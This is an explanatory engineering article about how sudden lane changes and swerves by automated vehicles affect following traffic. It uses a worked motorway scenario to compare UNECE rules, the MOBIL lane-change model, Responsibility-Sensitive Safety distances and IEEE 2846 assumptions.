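# Sudden lane changes by automated vehicles and their effects on the traffic behind

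## Lane changes, the vehicles behind and the degrees of automation

An automated vehicle steers and controls its own speed, with or without a human driver supervising. When it changes lane in traffic, it takes up road that another driver was about to use, and that driver may have to brake. This is usually trivial, but it becomes dangerous when the driver behind has little notice or room, or is travelling much faster.

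In one possible scenario, an automated car is driving at 90 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway with two lanes each way and traffic driving on the right. It meets a broken-down van standing in its lane and moves left. Another driver is 35 metres behind it in the left-hand lane, travelling at 126 km/h.

The automated car is the lane-changer, moving from the starting lane to the target lane. The faster car becomes its new follower, and for that driver the manoeuvre is a cut-in, in which another vehicle enters space that was empty a moment ago. The old follower is the car that had been behind the automated car in the starting lane. It now has a stationary van in front of it, which the automated car may have hidden until then.

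After a sudden lane change, the new follower may hit the automated car, or may brake in time but be hit by the next driver back. Even without a crash, the new follower may brake and the driver behind may brake slightly harder, causing a slowdown that travels backwards along the lane after the automated car has driven on. Engineers call the growth of such a disturbance from car to car string instability.

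### The stages of a lane change

*Analysis of Lane-Change Crashes and Near-Crashes* (Fitch, Lee and colleagues, 2009) quotes a mean duration of 5.8 seconds for lane changes on highways, from a 1997 pilot study. Individual lane changes in the studies it reviews lasted from about one second to more than sixteen, partly because researchers define the start of a lane change differently.

The vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes technical rules that many countries adopt. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, sets out a fixed sequence for lane changes. The procedure begins when the direction indicator comes on. The vehicle then moves sideways towards the lane marking. The crossing starts when the tyre of the nearest front wheel passes the outer edge of the marking and ends when the rear wheels are fully over. The vehicle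 then settles into a stable position in its new lane, and the indicator goes off.

Under the regulation, only the crossing counts as the "lane change manoeuvre", but the drift before it may matter most to the driver behind. Purushothaman and Manjunath (2019), in *Analysis and modelling of drivers’ responses to safety-critical lane changes*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, analysed video of 89 lane changes by heavy vehicles, filmed from the car behind. They marked five moments in each: the first sideways movement, the first front wheel touching the marking, the first and second rear wheels touching it, and completion. The following drivers braked mainly in response to the sideways movement, alone or together with the indicator. All of these were safety-critical cases with human drivers and large vehicles, so the result may not hold for a car making an ordinary lane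 change. It is still a reason not to assume that an indicator alone has warned the driver behind.

### Planned, minimum-risk and evasive lane changes

Whether the automated car's move is routine depends largely on when the van came into view. If it appeared 400 metres away, the car has 16 seconds at its present speed. It can signal, let the faster car go by, and slow down behind the van if no space opens. This is a planned lane change, made to overtake, follow a route or leave a blocked lane. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, uses the term "regular lane change".

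A minimum-risk lane change happens while the system is bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, for instance on the hard shoulder, because something has failed or the driver has not responded to a request to take over. Under Regulation 157, the system must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins the stopping manoeuvre, although it can begin at once after a severe failure. The vehicle may be slowing down as it changes lanes, which makes the manoeuvre difficult for the vehicle behind it in the new lane.

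An evasive lane change is a swerve across a marking to avoid an imminent collision. UNECE treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it. For a car approaching a stationary van at 90 km/h, that point comes about 62 metres from the van, before allowing for any delay in the brakes. The regulation's term is "evasive lane crossing", which fits because the car need not end up in the other lane. It may put its wheels over the line, pass the obstacle and come back, by which time the driver in the next lane may have braked hard.

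(UNECE has amended the 2023 text since. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an adopted supplement that limits planned lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle an approaching vehicle's speed.)

Recordings of human drivers show how much a swerve reduces the warning other road users get. Fitch and colleagues found three lane-change crashes and 132 near-crashes in recordings of 241 people who each drove their own car around Washington, DC, for about a year. The comparison below covers the near-crashes in which the recorded driver was changing lanes.

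| Human drivers, near-crashes only | Planned, to the left | Evasive, to the left | Planned, to the right | Evasive, to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 26 | 17 | 25 | 15 |
| Drivers who signalled | 85% | 24% | 72% | 33% |
| Average signalling time beforehand | 3.4 s | 1.5 s | 3.9 s | 1.3 s |
| First movement to crossing the marking | 1.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| No glance at mirrors or side window in the previous 8 s | 17% | 33% | 36% | 43% |

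These are small numbers, and every event was a near-crash, so they are weak evidence about ordinary lane changes. The sideways movement was only 0.3 or 0.4 seconds quicker in a swerve. The traffic behind had less warning mainly because drivers left the indicator off or switched it on late.

An automated vehicle should do better than a human driver on some of these rows. It can monitor its surroundings without the head movements a driver needs, and it can switch on the indicator as soon as it starts to steer. However, if it has to change lanes one second after a hazard appears, it cannot signal three seconds in advance.

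### What makes a lane change sudden

The same steering movement can be harmless with an empty lane behind and alarming with a fast car there. It makes more sense, then, to define "sudden" from the new follower's side than by how sharply the lane-changer steers. Four quantities do most of the work:

- the warning time, from the first visible cue (indicator or drift) to the moment the vehicle crosses the marking;
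- the gap between the two vehicles at that moment;
- the difference in their speeds;
- any braking by the lane-changer once it is in the lane.

A lane change is more sudden when there is less warning, the gap is smaller, the vehicle behind is closing faster, or the vehicle changing lanes brakes harder afterwards. A driver's ability to cope with each of these depends partly on reaction time.

Researchers usually combine the gap and the speeds into two measures. The *time gap* is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's speed. In the motorway scene, the new follower is 35 metres behind the automated car and travelling at 35 metres per second (126 km/h), so the time gap is 1.0 second. The *time to collision* is the same distance divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. The automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second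 and the time to collision is 3.5 seconds.

Both time to collision and time gap are needed. If the new follower had also been driving at 90 km/h, the gap would not be closing, so there would be no time to collision and the situation would look safe by that measure. The time gap, however, would be 1.4 seconds, which is all the margin the follower would have if the automated car suddenly braked.

Time to collision also has a weakness that bears directly on cut-ins: it assumes that both vehicles hold their speed. If the automated car brakes at a moderate 2 m/s² from the moment it enters the lane, perhaps because traffic ahead is slower, the new follower has about 2.7 seconds before impact instead of 3.5. That is why braking after entry needs its own place on the list. (Regulation 157 sets 2 m/s² as the general ceiling for a system's braking during a lane change, with exceptions for emergencies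 and some safe stops.)

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) gives an idea of how human drivers change lanes. Its data come from 98 sedans around Ann Arbor, Michigan, equipped to record other vehicles moving in up to 75 metres ahead. In 173,692 of the 403,581 lane changes recorded, or 43 per cent, the sedan was closing on the vehicle that had just moved in.

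When the vehicle behind was closing in, the distance that drivers changing lanes left behind them hardly varied with speed, so the time gap was shorter at higher speeds. But time to collision tended to be longer at higher speeds, because the two vehicles' speeds were closer. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore make fast roads look safer or more dangerous than they are.

Zhao and colleagues' model describes the traffic at the moment the middle of the vehicle crosses the marking, and it holds the lane-changer's speed constant. It includes the gap and the speed difference but omits warning time and later braking, two of the factors that distinguish a sudden cut-in from an ordinary one.

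### Lane-change crashes among human drivers

Studies often cite a figure of 240,000 to 610,000 police-reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States. Zhao and colleagues gave it in the present tense in 2016, as did Purushothaman and Manjunath in 2019, but the figure is historical, since Fitch and colleagues took it from sources dated 1994 and 2001.

Wang (2019) gives newer figures in *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. From 2011 to 2015, there were on average 503,070 lane-change and merging crashes a year, or 8.7 per cent of all police-reported crashes. They killed 542 people and injured about 188,000 a year. These figures are also dated, and they exclude crashes set off by heavy lorries because Wang counted only those in which a passenger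 vehicle made the critical move.

Nearly three quarters of these crashes were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, unlike the motorway scene. This fits an older finding, cited by Fitch and colleagues, that 78 per cent of lane-change collisions happened at closing speeds below 15 mph (24 km/h). Typically the other vehicle is alongside or just behind, often in the blind spot, and the driver changing lane has not noticed it. Researchers call this the proximity case. The scene with the van is a fast-approach case, where there is a real gap but the new follower is closing it quickly. Such crashes are uncommon but potentially severe.

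Wang's figures are consistent with this. About 48,700 of the crashes each year were rear-end collisions. They made up a tenth of all the crashes but caused 128 of the 542 deaths, or 2.6 deaths per thousand crashes, compared with 0.9 for sideswipes. Higher closing speeds are a likely reason, though Wang did not test this.

The count probably misses some of the harm to following traffic. If the new follower brakes in time but the next car hits it from behind, the lane-changer may have driven on by the time the drivers exchange details. Police could then reasonably record an ordinary rear-end crash, of which Wang counted 1.7 million a year. It is unknown how many of those began with another vehicle's lane change.

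### Who is supervising

None of those crash figures reports automated vehicles separately, and "automated" can describe very different systems. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation in all conditions). For lane changes, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2, a driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Some of these systems can start a lane change themselves, but UNECE states in Regulation 171 that the driver is responsible for the manoeuvre whether the driver or the system starts it, and that the system may fail to recognise some conditions. If the car in the motorway scene has Level 2, the driver should already have seen the van, and the fast car in the mirror, and should be ready to stop the manoeuvre.

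From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions. A human must still take over on request at Level 3, while a Level 4 system has to cope even if no one responds. Nobody is checking the mirror while the system drives, so the system alone must judge whether a fast car approaching from behind leaves room for a lane change. Regulation 157 covers one such system, for motorways. In June 2026 the same UN forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

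It is therefore risky to apply evidence from Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise, to driverless cars, or the reverse. A smooth record of Level 2 lane changes may be largely due to drivers who cancelled the bad ones, and a poor record may be due to drivers who had stopped paying attention. Neither record would show how the software would perform alone, and a driverless car's record shows just as little about how a system designed for a supervising driver would perform.

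Findings about how drivers respond to a given cut-in should apply across degrees of automation, unless drivers behave differently around vehicles that they recognise as automated. The new follower faces the same 35-metre gap and the same closing speed of 10 metres a second whether a person or a system is steering the car ahead. Evidence on how often such cut-ins occur has to be kept separate for each kind of system.

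Crash totals are hard to compare between the two kinds of system. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes for both, but they learn of those crashes in different ways. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and many record little about the moments before a crash, so, as NHTSA warns, a manufacturer may never hear of one unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA also does not adjust the totals for the number of vehicles on the road or the miles they drive. A higher total for one kind of system may mean only that there are more of those cars, or that a larger share of their crashes is reported.

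## How an automated vehicle checks for room before a planned lane change

If the automated car in the motorway scene detects the broken-down van from 300 metres away, it has 12 seconds before reaching it, which is enough for a planned lane change. It has to detect any vehicle approaching from behind in the left-hand lane, predict what that vehicle will do, check the gap, signal and move across. A mistake at any of these steps can make a routine lane change sudden for the new follower.

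### Choosing when to change lanes

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, divide a lane change into strategic, tactical and operational stages. At the strategic stage, the driver has a reason to be in another lane, such as an exit or a blocked lane ahead. At the tactical stage, the driver prepares by speeding up or slowing down to line up with a gap, and drivers in the target lane may make room. At the operational stage, the driver judges whether changing lanes immediately is both safe and worthwhile.

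A car that starts late has fewer gaps to choose from. Suppose an automated car travelling at 25 m/s has to change lanes for an exit. Three seconds of signalling and an average lane change of 5.8 seconds take about nine seconds in total. If the car starts 300 metres before the exit, it can wait only three seconds for a suitable gap, compared with 31 seconds if it starts a kilometre before. The danger is that the car will accept a gap near the exit that it would have rejected earlier, even though missing the exit would only make the journey longer.

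Simulations can leave out this problem. PTV Group's *How the Automatic Lane Change (ALC) Decision Model works*, written for users of a traffic simulator, describes a model that covers voluntary lane changes but not mandatory ones.

### Detecting the new follower and predicting its movement

The car must detect traffic far behind it in the target lane before it starts to signal. Suppose it signals for three seconds and takes another second to reach the lane marking. A new follower that is 10 m/s faster gains 40 metres over those four seconds. If the car needs a gap of 70 metres when it crosses the marking, it has to detect the follower at least 110 metres back before it switches on the indicator. Each second of delay in detection, for example because a bend or a lorry hides the follower, reduces the gap by another 10 metres.

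A small error in measuring a follower's speed can also make the time to collision look much longer than it is. A follower 70 metres back at 35 m/s is seven seconds from a collision with a car travelling at 25 m/s. If the sensors measure the follower's speed as 30 m/s, 14 per cent too low, the time to collision appears to be 14 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, recommend at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any given object. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving systems.

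Predicting that the follower in the target lane will hold its speed is simplest, but it overestimates the gap if the follower is accelerating. At an acceleration of 1 m/s², a gap that would have shrunk from 110 metres to 70 in four seconds shrinks to 62 instead, and the follower is then travelling at 39 m/s. The follower's driver may also see the indicator and slow down to make room, or speed up to close the gap. The automated vehicle therefore has to keep updating its prediction until it has changed lanes.

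### The MOBIL rule

In 2007, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"), a widely used rule for the operational stage. They designed it for simulating traffic, and other researchers have since applied it to automated cars.

MOBIL relies on a second model to predict how each driver will accelerate or brake. Kesting and colleagues use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

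$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. The driver's desired gap $s^*$ depends on a minimum distance $s_0$, a preferred time gap $T$, a maximum acceleration $a$ and a comfortable braking rate $b$. The model predicts hard braking when the actual gap is much smaller than the desired gap.

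MOBIL first limits the braking that the lane change would impose on the new follower:

$$\tilde a_n \geq -b_{\text{safe}}$$

The tilde marks the predicted acceleration after the lane change. Kesting and colleagues set $b_{\text{safe}}$ at about 4 m/s², a lenient safety limit that is twice the braking rate they treat as comfortable for a normal driver.

If the lane change passes that test, it must also be worth making. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, write the condition as:

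$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The subscripts stand for the lane-changer ($c$), the new follower ($n$) and the old follower ($o$). The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the other two drivers' gains and losses count. At $p=0$ the lane-changer ignores them, and at $p=1$ they count as much as its own. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ rules out lane changes that bring hardly any benefit.

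Suppose the van is 300 metres ahead and the left-hand lane is clear in front. The nearest car in that lane is 60 metres behind, travelling at 30 m/s, and there is no old follower. With Kesting and colleagues' settings for a normal driver, the automated car would accelerate at 0.16 m/s² if it stayed in its lane and at 0.96 m/s² if it moved, a gain of 0.80. The new follower would go from accelerating at 0.48 m/s² to braking at 2.80 m/s², a loss of 3.28. That is within the braking limit, so politeness decides the matter:

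| Distance to the van | Automated car's gain | Total at p = 0 | Total at p = 0.5 | Decision at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.84 | Moves at p = 0, waits at p = 0.5 |
| 150 m | 3.19 | 3.19 | 1.55 | Moves in both cases |

In the second row, the gap behind is the same, but the van is closer, so the automated car would have to brake if it stayed in its lane. Its gain from changing lanes now outweighs the new follower's loss even at a politeness factor of 0.5, although the new follower would have to brake just as hard as before. Under MOBIL, the less room a car has ahead, the less the new follower's loss affects the decision, until only the braking limit protects the driver behind.

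The decision also depends on how accurately the model predicts braking. Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that the IDM overreacts to the small gaps that cut-ins create. In the example, the new follower could avoid a collision by braking immediately at little more than 0.2 m/s², although no gap would remain once the speeds matched. If the model predicted braking of 0.5 m/s² instead of 2.8, the polite car would change lanes at 300 metres as well.

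MOBIL accounts for only one follower in each lane, at one instant. Hou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact*, estimated from Japanese traffic data that a lane change affected 5.6 vehicles in the target lane on average. Because the formula includes the old follower, a pushy driver can induce a slower one ahead to move aside, as *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* notes.

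### The RSS safe distance

MOBIL's braking limit assumes that the lane-changer drives on normally after it enters the lane. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, also allows for the possibility that it brakes hard. The minimum safe distance between a rear car and a front car is:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ \rho\,\frac{v_r+v_\rho}{2}+\frac{v_\rho^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}, \qquad v_\rho = v_r + a_r\rho$$

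The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, and $\rho$ is the response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to $a_r$, reaching at most $v_\rho$, and it must then brake at $b_r$ or harder. The front car may brake at up to $b_f$. A negative result counts as zero.

In an illustrative case, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the front car brakes hard, at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a one-second response time, then brakes gently, at 4 m/s². It covers 31 metres before it starts to brake and another 128 metres before it stops, while the front car stops in 56 metres. The safe distance is the difference, about 103 metres, whereas a one-second time gap at that speed is only 30 metres.

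Much of that distance comes from the assumption that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear car. If both braked at 4 m/s², 47 metres would be enough. (Anyone checking these figures should use the original formula. The version in De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, adds the rear car's speed twice in the term for its braking distance, apparently by mistake, and would give 455 metres.)

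One of the five principles of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is "Do not cut-in recklessly". Under RSS, two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the duty to respond depends on which margin they lost last. If the lane-changer drifts towards the target lane when the lengthwise gap is already too short, it must stop moving sideways. If it enters with a safe gap that later becomes too short, the car behind must brake. The lane-changer therefore needs at least the safe distance behind it before it moves close to the other car's path.

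The table compares the gap each rule would require behind an automated car travelling at 25 m/s. The MOBIL figures use Kesting and colleagues' settings for an aggressive driver, because their normal driver's desired speed is below 35 m/s. The RSS figures use the values above.

| New follower's speed | MOBIL braking limit | RSS safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 15 m | 78 m |
| 30 m/s | 38 m | 120 m |
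| 35 m/s | 70 m | 168 m |

In the original motorway scene, with a follower 35 metres back at 35 m/s, both rules would stop the car from changing lanes. But if its sensors underestimated the follower's speed as 30 m/s, MOBIL's required gap would fall from 70 to 38 metres, and the car could pull out with only about four seconds left before a collision. When both vehicles are travelling at the same speed, MOBIL would allow a time gap of just 0.6 seconds, which leaves the following driver almost no time to react if the lane-changer brakes.

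Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars on a multi-lane road will collide if they all respond as RSS requires. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a proof made with theorem-proving software, but it covers only the lengthwise direction. These proofs hold only while drivers stay within the assumed limits. If the driver behind takes two seconds to respond instead of one, the safe distance at 30 m/s rises from 103 to 152 metres.

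### Whether waiting for a safe gap blocks traffic

A car that needs 103 metres clear behind it may wait indefinitely to enter a lane where drivers travel at 30 m/s and keep one second, or 30 metres, apart. It could end up stopped behind the van and become an obstacle itself.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly object that a car allowed to change lanes only when it disturbs nobody would block traffic. They argue that a driver can take reasonable care and still affect other people. RSS therefore allows a lane change that makes the new follower brake, as long as the required braking stays within the assumed limits. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the same principle for ordinary following, arguing that a car that allowed for every conceivable action by others would keep extremely long distances, worsen traffic flow and probably annoy other drivers.

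The rule that the follower must be left undisturbed works better in the motorway example than in traffic moving at one speed. In that example, the follower is closing at 10 m/s and cannot continue undisturbed for long, however big the gap, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would accept a gap of 168 metres. When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the follower never catches up, so the "undisturbed" rule, taken literally, would accept any gap the car could fit into. RSS with the same values would require 103 metres.

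So the dispute is largely about the numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this. Assuming harder braking by the front car covers more emergencies but makes driving more defensive. If the assumed braking had no limit, the formula would treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) likewise treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one, which depends on what a particular society accepts. (UN rules set a minimum gap of their own, the critical distance.)

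An automated car that lacks room to change lanes can wait, adjust its speed to line up with a longer gap, or signal early to give another driver time to make room. If the target lane is clear well ahead, designers might reasonably assume that the car will not need to brake at 8 m/s² just after entering, which would shorten the gap it needs.

*Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) cites two studies in which automated vehicles sharing the road with human drivers could improve both traffic flow and safety by using high politeness factors, which give more weight to the effects on other drivers.

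### What IEEE 2846 adds

Applying RSS requires deciding what behaviour a car should expect from other drivers. IEEE standard 2846 (IEEE, 2022) lists the minimum assumptions about this that developers of automated driving systems must consider. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE defines as technically possible and likely enough to have a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

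Developers must consider upper bounds on the acceleration and response time of a vehicle behind the automated car, and a lower bound on its braking. The RSS formula uses the same three quantities to describe the rear car. The standard sets no numbers for them, so one manufacturer could choose a response time of one second and another two, and their cars would require 103 and 152 metres respectively in the same traffic.

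Researchers have started to fill in the values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives bounds for four of the standard's scenarios from recorded traffic, but leaves motorways for later work. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that it does not guarantee safety in all scenarios. A car could therefore make sensible assumptions about vehicles approaching from behind in the lane it is entering and still pull out in front of one it had failed to detect.

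The 2022 scenarios include driving between a vehicle in front and one behind, but it took an amendment, 2846a, to add lane changes. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft was already on sale and formal publication was due that summer. The working group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, so companies that develop automated driving vote on what counts as foreseeable.

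### Planners that learn

Some planners learn when to change lanes instead of following a written rule. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one that learns by trial and error. It also describes a version of MOBIL with politeness factors of 1 for vehicles to the side and 0.5 for those behind, both chosen by rule of thumb. Anyone can see from these factors how much weight MOBIL gives other drivers. A learned planner may have no such number, so engineers would have to test how it treats a fast vehicle behind. Because the paper is from 2019, it is weak evidence about the planners in use today.

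Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does not depend on how a car chooses its manoeuvres, so engineers can use it as a separate check. The planner proposes a lane change, and the check rejects it if the gap is too short. This protects the vehicle behind in the new lane from a planning error, but not from a wrong speed estimate that both the planner and the check use.

### Signalling and moving across

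Once the gap passes the test, the car switches on its indicator. The gap may be too short three seconds later, so the car has to check it again before starting to drift toward the next lane. It also should not rely on the indicator alone, because the following drivers in Purushothaman and Manjunath's study reacted mainly to the drift.

The car can help the new follower by speeding up as it crosses. If it enters the lane at 25 m/s and accelerates to 30 m/s, the closing speed of a follower travelling at 35 m/s falls from 10 m/s to 5 m/s. Slowing down while crossing is an error, perhaps made because the system has only just detected slower traffic ahead in the target lane. The lane change is complete when the car has settled in the lane at a speed that lets the new follower restore its time gap without braking hard.

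### Abandoning a lane change

If the new follower is faster than expected, the car may have to abandon the lane change, and it has little time to do so without crossing the lane marking. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side. If it is moving sideways at 1 m/s, takes half a second to respond and then slows its sideways movement at 1 m/s², it drifts another metre before that movement stops. It will therefore cross the marking even if it abandons the lane change straight away.

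After a reckless cut-in, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires the lane-changer to stop moving towards the other car, but not necessarily to return to its starting lane. This may leave it straddling the lane marking, so it still needs a plan for getting out of that position. The car now behind it must avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another, even though the lane-changer is at fault.

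An automated car can return to its original lane as suddenly as it left. Hou and colleagues explain that when a vehicle leaves a lane, the drivers behind may speed up and close the gap. An automated car that returns a few seconds later may therefore cut in on the driver who was behind it, and in the motorway scene it would also have to brake for the van. The driver in the left-hand lane may already have braked for the lane change that the car didn't complete. In San Francisco in 2017, a motorcycle and an automated car collided after the car had abandoned a lane change.

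Some safety proofs do not cover a vehicle that returns to its previous lane partway through a lane change. De Iaco and colleagues, who extend Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to swerves, assume that a vehicle never goes back once it has moved far enough across.

A car may also repeatedly reverse its decision because its estimates fluctuate around the limit. With a minimum gap of 70 metres, a follower measured at 71, 69 and then 71 metres would make the lane change acceptable, unacceptable and acceptable again. According to a lecture handout from Mustansiriyah University (2023), MOBIL's threshold reduces such reversals when the benefit is marginal. It does not prevent them when estimates fluctuate around the braking limit. One remedy is to require a longer gap to start a lane change than to continue it, so that a small measurement error does not send the car back across the marking.

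## When an automated vehicle swerves instead of braking

A planned lane change needs several seconds, but a bend or a tall lorry ahead can hide an obstacle until the car is too close for one. Suppose the automated car in the motorway scene detects the broken-down van only 45 metres ahead. At 90 km/h it would reach the van in 1.8 seconds, which is too little time to signal and wait for a gap. It can brake hard and stay in its lane, or swerve into the left-hand lane, where the faster car is approaching.

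### Comparing the two distances

A car that brakes at a constant rate needs a distance that grows with the square of its speed. A car that swerves needs only enough time to move sideways past the obstacle, and that time hardly depends on its forward speed. The quickest way to shift sideways by a distance $y$ and finish travelling straight is to accelerate sideways for the first half of the shift and decelerate for the second. Each half takes $\sqrt{y/a_{\text{lat}}}$, where $a_{\text{lat}}$ is the sideways acceleration. At a speed $v$ and a braking rate $a$, the distances are:

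$$d_{\text{brake}}=\frac{v^2}{2a},\qquad d_{\text{swerve}}=v\times 2\sqrt{\frac{y}{a_{\text{lat}}}}$$

If the car has to move 3 metres sideways at 4 m/s², the swerve takes 1.73 seconds at any speed. The table compares the swerve with braking at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 16 m | 26 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 45 m | 43 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 64 m | 52 m |
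| 35 m/s (126 km/h) | 88 m | 61 m |

Braking and swerving need the same distance at about 87 km/h. The automated car is travelling at 90 km/h, so swerving would need little more than a metre less than braking, which is too small a gain to justify pulling out in front of a faster car. At 126 km/h, swerving would need 27 metres less.

These figures assume a dry road, no delay and steering that takes effect instantly. A delay adds the same distance to both manoeuvres (12.5 metres for half a second at 90 km/h), so it does not change the speed at which they need equal distances. In practice, steering and braking both take time to build up. If the sideways acceleration needs 0.2 seconds to reach its full value, the swerve takes 1.94 seconds and, at 30 m/s, covers 58 metres instead of 52.

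By this formula, swerving compares better with braking when the road is slippery. If both limits fall by half, the braking distance doubles but the swerving distance grows by only 41 per cent, and the two distances are equal at 62 km/h. However, the formula leaves out skidding, and the risk of skidding is a good reason not to swerve on a slippery road.

Braking also makes a crash less severe when it can't prevent one, which the table leaves out. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 52 metres from the van, cannot stop in time, but if it brakes at 7 m/s² it hits the van at 13 m/s, with about a fifth of its original kinetic energy. A car that misjudges a swerve may hit the van at nearly full speed, or hit something in the next lane.

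If the obstacle is moving steadily, the closing speed replaces the car's own speed in both formulas. A car travelling at 30 m/s behind one doing 20 m/s needs 7 metres to brake and 17 metres to swerve. Swerving therefore helps mainly when the obstacle is stationary or very slow, or when the vehicle ahead is about to stop. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (Chen et al., 2023) describes a simulation in which an automated car travelling at 25 m/s was 26 metres behind a car doing 16.7 m/s when that car braked hard. The system calculated that it needed 42.3 metres to brake safely, so it steered. Had the front car kept its speed, braking at 7 m/s² would have taken about 5 metres, so the choice to swerve can depend heavily on the system's prediction of what the vehicle ahead will do.

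### The warning left for the vehicles behind

A car whose tyre is 0.85 metres from the lane marking reaches it in 1.3 seconds in a planned lane change, accelerating sideways at 1 m/s², and in 0.65 seconds in a swerve at 4 m/s². The planned change also gives the new follower about three seconds of signalling, or 4.3 seconds of warning in all. Most of the warning lost in a swerve is therefore the missing signal. The same was true of the human drivers whom Fitch and colleagues recorded.

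Braking before a swerve gives the follower in the new lane less time to avoid a collision. Suppose the follower is 35 metres back and closing at 10 m/s. If the automated car swerves at once and keeps its speed, the follower has 3.5 seconds before a collision. If the car instead brakes at 7 m/s² for one second and then swerves, the gap shrinks to 21.5 metres, the closing speed rises to 17 m/s, and the follower has 1.3 seconds. A system that is slow to decide can therefore put the follower in more danger than one that promptly brakes or swerves.

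The old follower may have even less time. Suppose it is 30 metres behind the automated car, also at 90 km/h, that both cars can brake at 7 m/s², and that the automated car is 4.5 metres long. If the automated car brakes for the van, the old follower's driver sees the brake lights and has 1.2 seconds to react. If the automated car swerves, the driver may not see the van until the car has moved 1.5 metres aside, which takes 0.87 seconds, and then has about half a second to start braking.

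### Following distances that allow for a swerve

If a car can avoid an obstacle by swerving in less distance than it needs to brake, it could in principle follow the vehicle ahead more closely. De Iaco and colleagues calculated how much more closely, extending RSS, whose safe distance assumes that the rear car can only brake. They considered four cases:

- the rear car brakes for a braking car, as in the original RSS;
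- the rear car swerves around a braking car;
- the rear car brakes behind a swerving car;
- the rear car swerves behind a swerving car.

In the model, a swerving car keeps its speed and follows two circular arcs, first towards the next lane and then back to straight ahead. The calculation of how far it travels before it is clear of the vehicle ahead allows for the car's corners, which swing out as it turns. The model combines the cases into one following distance, with a proof that cars on a straight road will not collide if all of them keep that distance and no car brakes and swerves at the same time.

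The required distance depends on the speeds of the next two vehicles ahead, because the nearer one may swerve and leave the car behind facing the one beyond it. That is the old follower's position behind the van. For these cases De Iaco and colleagues double the response time, since one vehicle has to react before the next can. (Their published formula lists the distance for braking behind a swerving car twice. The proof needs one of those entries to be the distance for swerving around a braking car.)

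The proposed distance was up to 42 per cent shorter than the braking-only distance. The speed above which swerving helped depended on how hard the rear car could brake:

| Rear car's braking | Swerving shortens the distance above |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 8.1 m/s (29 km/h) |
| 3 m/s² | 11.4 m/s (41 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 14.6 m/s (53 km/h) |

These speeds are low because the braking is gentle. De Iaco and colleagues limited it to 2 m/s² to keep passengers comfortable and protect vehicles following closely behind. The threshold rises by about 3.2 m/s for each extra 1 m/s² of braking. If that trend continued, the threshold for emergency braking at 7 m/s² would be near 24 m/s, provided the swerve stayed as gentle as in their study. They also assumed a response time of 0.1 seconds, which a computer might achieve but a human driver would not, so the 42 per cent saving is a poor guide to mixed traffic.

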